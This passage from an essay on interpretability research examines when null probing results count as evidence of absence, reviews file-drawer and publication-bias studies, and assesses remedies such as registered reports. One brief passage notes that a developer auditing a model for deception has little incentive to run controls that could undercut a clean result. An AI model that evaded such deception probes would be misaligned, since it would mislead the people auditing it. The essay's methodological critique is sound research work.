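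Evidence of absence can also accumulate across methods, provided they do not share a weakness. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a trait. Each of three methods detects the trait 80% of the time when it is present and gives a false alarm 5% of the time when it is absent. One null result lowers the probability to 17%, and three independent null results lower it to about 1%.

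Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the labels are so poor that none of the methods can work. Three null results then lower the probability only to about 10%. More methods with the same labels would hardly lower it further, so the auditor would learn more from a new set of labels than from a fourth probe.

People who claim that a property is present should also state in advance what form it takes, where it should appear and how strong it should be. If they respond to every null result by proposing a more elaborate code, their claim no longer predicts anything. Similarly, Eftekharizadeh does not count a success as evidence when researchers keep replacing failed methods until one succeeds.

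The objection is correct that no set of experiments can show that a model does not represent X in any form. If the prompt determines X, the injectivity theorem implies that the information is almost certainly there. But an auditor who wants to know whether a probe could serve as an alarm for X needs only a bounded null for that probe, on texts like those it would monitor.

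## Why publication incentives favour overstated negatives

Authors who complete a form like Sion's give up time and, often, a striking conclusion. The argument that publishing discourages them from doing so has three steps:

1. A plain null result is hard to publish.
2. "The model does not represent X" is easier to publish than "our probe did not find X".
3. Extra controls cost work and cannot make the bolder claim any bolder. They can only leave it standing or take it away.

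If all three are true, an author whose probe has failed does best to claim absence and stop there. There is good evidence that null results go unreported, although most of it comes from outside AI. The evidence that bold claims of absence do better is limited, and some of it suggests the opposite.

### The file drawer

Researchers call the stock of unpublished null results the "file drawer". It is hard to measure because an abandoned study usually leaves no trace. Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014), in *Publication Bias in the Social Sciences*, avoided this problem by using the records of TESS, an American programme that runs survey experiments for social scientists. Reviewers had vetted every proposal, and the programme required adequate sample sizes, so the null results did not simply come from poor studies.

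Of 221 experiments from 2002 to 2012, about 60% of those with strong results were published, compared with only about 20% of those with null results. Researchers had never written up 65% of the null results. Among the experiments they did write up, there was no significant link between the result and publication.

Twenty-six researchers explained by email why they had not written up a null result. Fifteen believed it had no chance of publication, and nine had moved on to other projects. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

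Moniz, Druckman and Freese (2023), in *Knowledge Production Processes*, repeated the exercise for later TESS experiments by surveying the researchers.

| TESS experiments | 2002–2012 | Late 2012 to early 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Null results never written up | 65% | 28% |
| Null results published | about 20% | 46% |
| Positive results published | about 60% | 75% |

The later figures cover 107 experiments, 46 of them with null results. When authors submitted their papers, journals published 81% of the null results and 82% of the positive ones. The published version of the study, *The file drawer problem in social science survey experiments* (2025), likewise traces the remaining problem to authors not writing up their null results.

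In this field, then, null results go unpublished partly because authors expect them to be rejected and do not submit them. But the equal acceptance rates do not prove that editors treat null and positive results alike, since authors may submit only their most convincing null results.

*What 11,000 researchers said about null results* describes a survey covering far more fields, in which the publisher Springer Nature questioned 11,069 researchers at the end of 2024. The survey defined a null result as one that did not confirm the desired hypothesis, which includes inconclusive results. Of the respondents, 53% had obtained such results, 98% saw value in them and 85% thought it important to share them. Of those who had obtained null results, 68% had shared them in some form, but only 30% had submitted them to a journal. Journals accepted 58% of these submissions, so only about 17% of the researchers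 with null results had published them there.

The respondents came from Springer Nature's audience and chose to take part, so people who care about null results are probably overrepresented. Computer science is not among the ten fields in the survey's breakdown. The figures are also not quite consistent, because 53% of the sample is about 5,900 people, but the later percentages are shares of 7,057. Springer Nature also has a commercial interest, because it recommends that funders help pay open-access fees for null results, and publishers collect those fees.

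Registered reports give a rough idea of how many negative results are missing from ordinary papers. Reviewers judge the plan before the study begins, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, checked the first hypothesis in each paper and found positive results in 44% of 71 registered reports in psychology, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues say a reduction in publication bias, false positives or both is a "plausible factor" in the gap. Researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, which would widen it.

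The closest evidence to interpretability comes from machine learning for physics. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviews 82 papers that compared the speed of machine learning with that of standard methods for solving the equations of fluid flow. Machine learning was faster in 76 of them and slower in four. The review also examines a random sample of abstracts from the wider field. Of the 232 that mentioned results, 220 gave only positive ones, 12 gave both positive and negative ones, and none gave only negative ones.

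A natural experiment in the same study suggests that authors leave out unfavourable comparisons. Physics-informed neural networks are popular but much slower than standard solvers for this kind of problem. In a random sample of 60 papers using them, only seven reported how their speed or amount of computation compared with a standard solver's, and five of those did so in the abstract. Among the 76 papers where machine learning did better, 61 put the comparison in the abstract. McGreivy and Hakim describe all this as evidence, but not proof, of biased reporting.

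### Whether a bold claim of absence is easier to publish

An unpublished null result misleads nobody about a particular model. Publication incentives produce overstated claims only if authors also gain something by turning "we did not find it" into "it is not there".

The NeurIPS requirement that a negative-results paper contradict a popular belief seems to reward overstated negatives. The claim that "language models do not represent syntax" would certainly meet this requirement, whereas a report that a linear probe at layer 20 was inconclusive would not.

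Researchers may also gain from negative claims about AI systems, because a paper that proposes a new method looks more useful if it first says that existing models fail. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) argues that language researchers often play down their field's successes, frequently in reaction to hype, and that this has led to many misleading or false claims about what the best systems cannot do. Bowman discusses how systems' limits are reported in general and does not measure how probing papers treat null results.

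Overstated negative claims may go uncorrected more easily in interpretability than in other parts of machine learning. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out that the field can accept papers purely for a new method and lacks the benchmarks that give applied work immediate feedback. They do not discuss negative claims specifically, but under these conditions a false claim that a model lacks some property can stand until someone tries a better probe.

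The best experiment on how researchers judge null results suggests that publication incentives work against them. In *The Null Result Penalty*, Chopra, Haaland and colleagues (2022) showed 480 economists descriptions of hypothetical studies. They randomly varied whether the estimated effect was large or close to zero, while keeping its standard error the same. The economists judged the null results 14.1 percentage points less likely to be published.

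Some descriptions also included a forecast by experts. When the experts had predicted a large effect, the penalty grew by another 6.3 points (95% interval 1.1 to 11.4), the opposite of what we would expect if surprise helped a null result. A forecast of no effect made no difference to the penalty.

This counts against the idea that surprising null results have an advantage, but it does not settle the question for probing. Only 3.4% of the invited economists took part, and they were guessing what journals would do. The experiment also did not compare a cautious null with a bold claim of absence. Moniz and colleagues cite evidence from political science that researchers favour null results when a replication overturns an earlier finding, so the effect of surprise may depend on whether the null contradicts a famous paper or only a forecast.

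### Why an author might skip the control

If a paper claims that a model does not represent X, adding a positive control can only leave that claim unchanged or, if the control fails, force the authors to drop it, as happened in Sion's first redesigned experiment. The control makes the evidence much better, but the authors benefit only if reviewers or readers look for it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether probing researchers avoid controls for this reason, but the fluid-flow review offers an indirect comparison. Of the 76 papers in which machine learning outperformed the standard approach, 60 had used a weak version of that approach, such as a slow algorithm or one set to needlessly high accuracy. McGreivy and Hakim reran ten of the comparisons with stronger standard methods, which outperformed machine learning in seven. Papers with fair comparisons also tended to report smaller gains.

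Many authors would therefore have lost their headline claim if they had used a stronger comparison. They may not have avoided it knowingly, since McGreivy and Hakim also blame a lack of expertise in numerical methods and little awareness of how much the choice of comparison matters. The same problem affects probing, where an author who has never heard of a planted control will leave it out whatever the incentives.

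### What selection does to the nulls that appear

If surprising null results had an advantage in publication, published nulls would be wrong more often, even if every author reported honestly. Suppose researchers probe for 1,000 properties, half of which their probes could decode. Their studies have 60% power (the chance of detecting a signal that is there) and give false detections 5% of the time. They miss 200 of the 500 decodable properties and correctly report nulls for 475 of the other 500. About 30% of the null results (200 of 675) are therefore misses.

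Now suppose that 80% of the properties are decodable. The researchers miss 320 of the 800 and correctly report 190 nulls for the rest, so about 63% of the nulls are misses. In general, if *d* is the share of properties that are decodable, the share of nulls that are misses is

*d*(1 − power) / [*d*(1 − power) + (1 − *d*)(1 − false-detection rate)].

| Share of properties that are decodable | Misses among nulls, 60% power | Misses among nulls, 90% power |
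|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 30% | 10% |
| 80% | 63% | 30% |

A null result is surprising when people expected the property to be there. If their expectations are reasonably accurate, surprising nulls come mostly from the bottom row of the table, where a null is most likely to be wrong.

To see the effect on a whole literature, suppose researchers test 1,000 properties from the top row and 1,000 from the bottom row, with 60% power. They get 840 unsurprising nulls, 80 of them misses, and 510 surprising ones, 320 of them misses. What readers see depends on which of these reach print:

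- **If journals publish both kinds at the same rate,** 30% of the published nulls are misses. A file drawer that swallows nulls at random makes them rarer but no less reliable.
- **If journals publish 30% of the surprising nulls and 10% of the others,** 44% are misses.
- **If journals publish 10% of the surprising nulls and 30% of the others,** as the economists' answers might suggest, only 18% are misses.

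These rates are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether surprise helps or hurts a result's chance of publication. They also count only properties that the probe could have decoded, so claims that the model as a whole lacks a property would be wrong more often.

### What nobody has counted

No one seems to have published a count of how often probing papers overstate a null result. Joshi and colleagues audited interpretability papers, but they did not set out to measure false claims of absence.

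Other fields have better figures. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* examined articles from ten journals and estimated that 81% of those discussing a non-significant effect may have treated it as no effect (95% interval 76% to 85%). The estimates were 82% for 2009, 85% for 2015 and 78% for 2021. *Reporting and interpreting non-significant results in animal cognition research* found that 18 of 63 statements in abstracts (29%) claimed there was no effect, while the rest were more cautious. The two percentages are not directly comparable because the first counts articles and the second counts statements.

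Neither figure shows that incentives are to blame, because many researchers may simply misunderstand what a non-significant result means. In a second experiment by Chopra and colleagues, PhD students and early-career researchers rated null results as much less precise than significant ones with the same standard error. They had nothing to gain from this mistake, and they probably make it in their own papers too.

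Incentives in interpretability arguably mostly produce the opposite error, overstated positives. "The model represents X" is the more attractive finding, and a researcher whose first probe fails can try other layers, labels and probe families until one succeeds. The failures then go unreported, and the success may be a fluke. The fluid-flow sample contains no purely negative abstracts, which is consistent with this.

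Li and colleagues' main finding about Othello-GPT was positive, so they did not need their negative claim about linear form to get the paper published. Hupkes and colleagues also stated their maxim about low accuracy in a paper centred on a successful probe. In cases like these, authors may overstate a negative because it is a side remark that nobody checks carefully.

This counterargument is probably right about most of the probing literature, where false claims of presence are likely the more common problem. It applies less well to safety audits. A developer that wants to release a model would welcome a probe that found no sign of deception, and has little reason to run a control that might make the result inconclusive.

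### What the proposed remedies would not fix

Registered reports address the file-drawer problem most directly. The journal accepts the paper before anyone knows the result, so authors do not need a bold claim to get it published. McGreivy and Hakim want machine-learning journals and conferences to offer registered reports.

But the guarantee helps only if the plan is sound. If reviewers approve a probing study without a positive control, the journal has committed to publishing a null that nobody can interpret. Reviewers would have to ask for the control, the smallest effect of interest and the sample size at the first stage, when there is still time to change them. Authors could still write an overstated title to gain citations or help a job application, unless the second round of review covers the wording.

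Preregistration on its own is weaker, because it does not oblige an author to write up a study or a journal to publish it. It does leave a public record of studies that would otherwise be unknown. But it cannot make an insensitive test sensitive, as Sion's preregistered null result showed.

AI research has little experience with either format. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025) report in *Reproducibility* that AI venues did not require preregistration, and that the preregistration workshops at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021 drew few submissions compared with the main conference. They recommend preregistration but acknowledge that it can make projects longer and more stressful, which is a drawback in a field that publishes so quickly.

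Much probing work is also exploratory, with researchers searching through layers and labels before they have a definite hypothesis. *Reporting all results efficiently* proposes a way to publish every result in the social sciences, but it relies on plans written before the analysis and leaves exploratory research for later. A similar scheme for probing would miss many of the searches that end in a null result.

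Dedicated venues would give researchers a place to publish null results. Only 15% of the researchers in Springer Nature's survey knew of a journal that actively encouraged such submissions, so publicizing existing venues might help even without new ones. Franco and colleagues suggest that these venues need high status, since researchers will not bother to write up null results for a journal that does nothing for their careers.

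A venue that selects for negative results can reward authors for making inconclusive ones sound negative. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams praise a NeurIPS workshop that ran a challenge to debunk common beliefs about deep learning. Such a challenge is a good way to attract strong negative findings, but an inconclusive result would be a poor entry.

In *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, Lee (2026) distinguishes between experiments with flawed methods, sound experiments that found nothing, and experiments where nobody can tell which of these happened. Without positive controls, most probing nulls belong to the third group. Lee warns that publishing many carelessly reported failures could be worse than not reporting them, and that little will change unless hiring and promotion committees give credit for publishing failures. A journal could help reduce careless reporting by requiring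 a label such as "inconclusive" or "bounded null" in the abstract, but it has no control over hiring and promotion.

The most radical remedy is to publish every hypothesis tested. In *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, Kendiukhov (2026) did this for scGPT and Geneformer, two models trained on gene activity in single cells. A language model proposed hypotheses about how the two models arrange genes internally, wrote and ran the experiments, and used the results to choose what to test next. It tested 141 hypotheses over 52 rounds.

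About 70 hypotheses were clearly negative, 30 were inconclusive and 40 were at least weakly positive. Roughly 27 of the positive results survived their main null control, and fewer than 15 survived the strictest one. At least 15 hypotheses had shown large effects that disappeared under stricter controls. Publishing only the successes would have been very misleading, and Kendiukhov presents the full list to guard against this.

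The paper's five kinds of control all guard against false positives. None shows that a test could have found a real structure, so they do not protect against overstated negatives. The section on negative results is headed "What the Models Do Not Encode", although Kendiukhov acknowledges that the databases used as labels are incomplete, so some of these results may come from missing labels.

For example, Kendiukhov tried 19 methods of matching each gene in one model to the same gene in the other. On average they picked the right gene less than 1% of the time, which Kendiukhov attributes to "an intrinsic property of these models" rather than to the methods. But in the same paper, another technique, canonical correlation analysis, picked the right gene 72% of the time. That technique learns from pairs of genes already known to match, so it may be solving an easier problem. Even so, its success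 is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that translating between the models gene by gene is impossible. Kendiukhov could have accurately concluded that none of these 19 methods could match the genes, and would have lost nothing by doing so, because the paper was already publishing every result.
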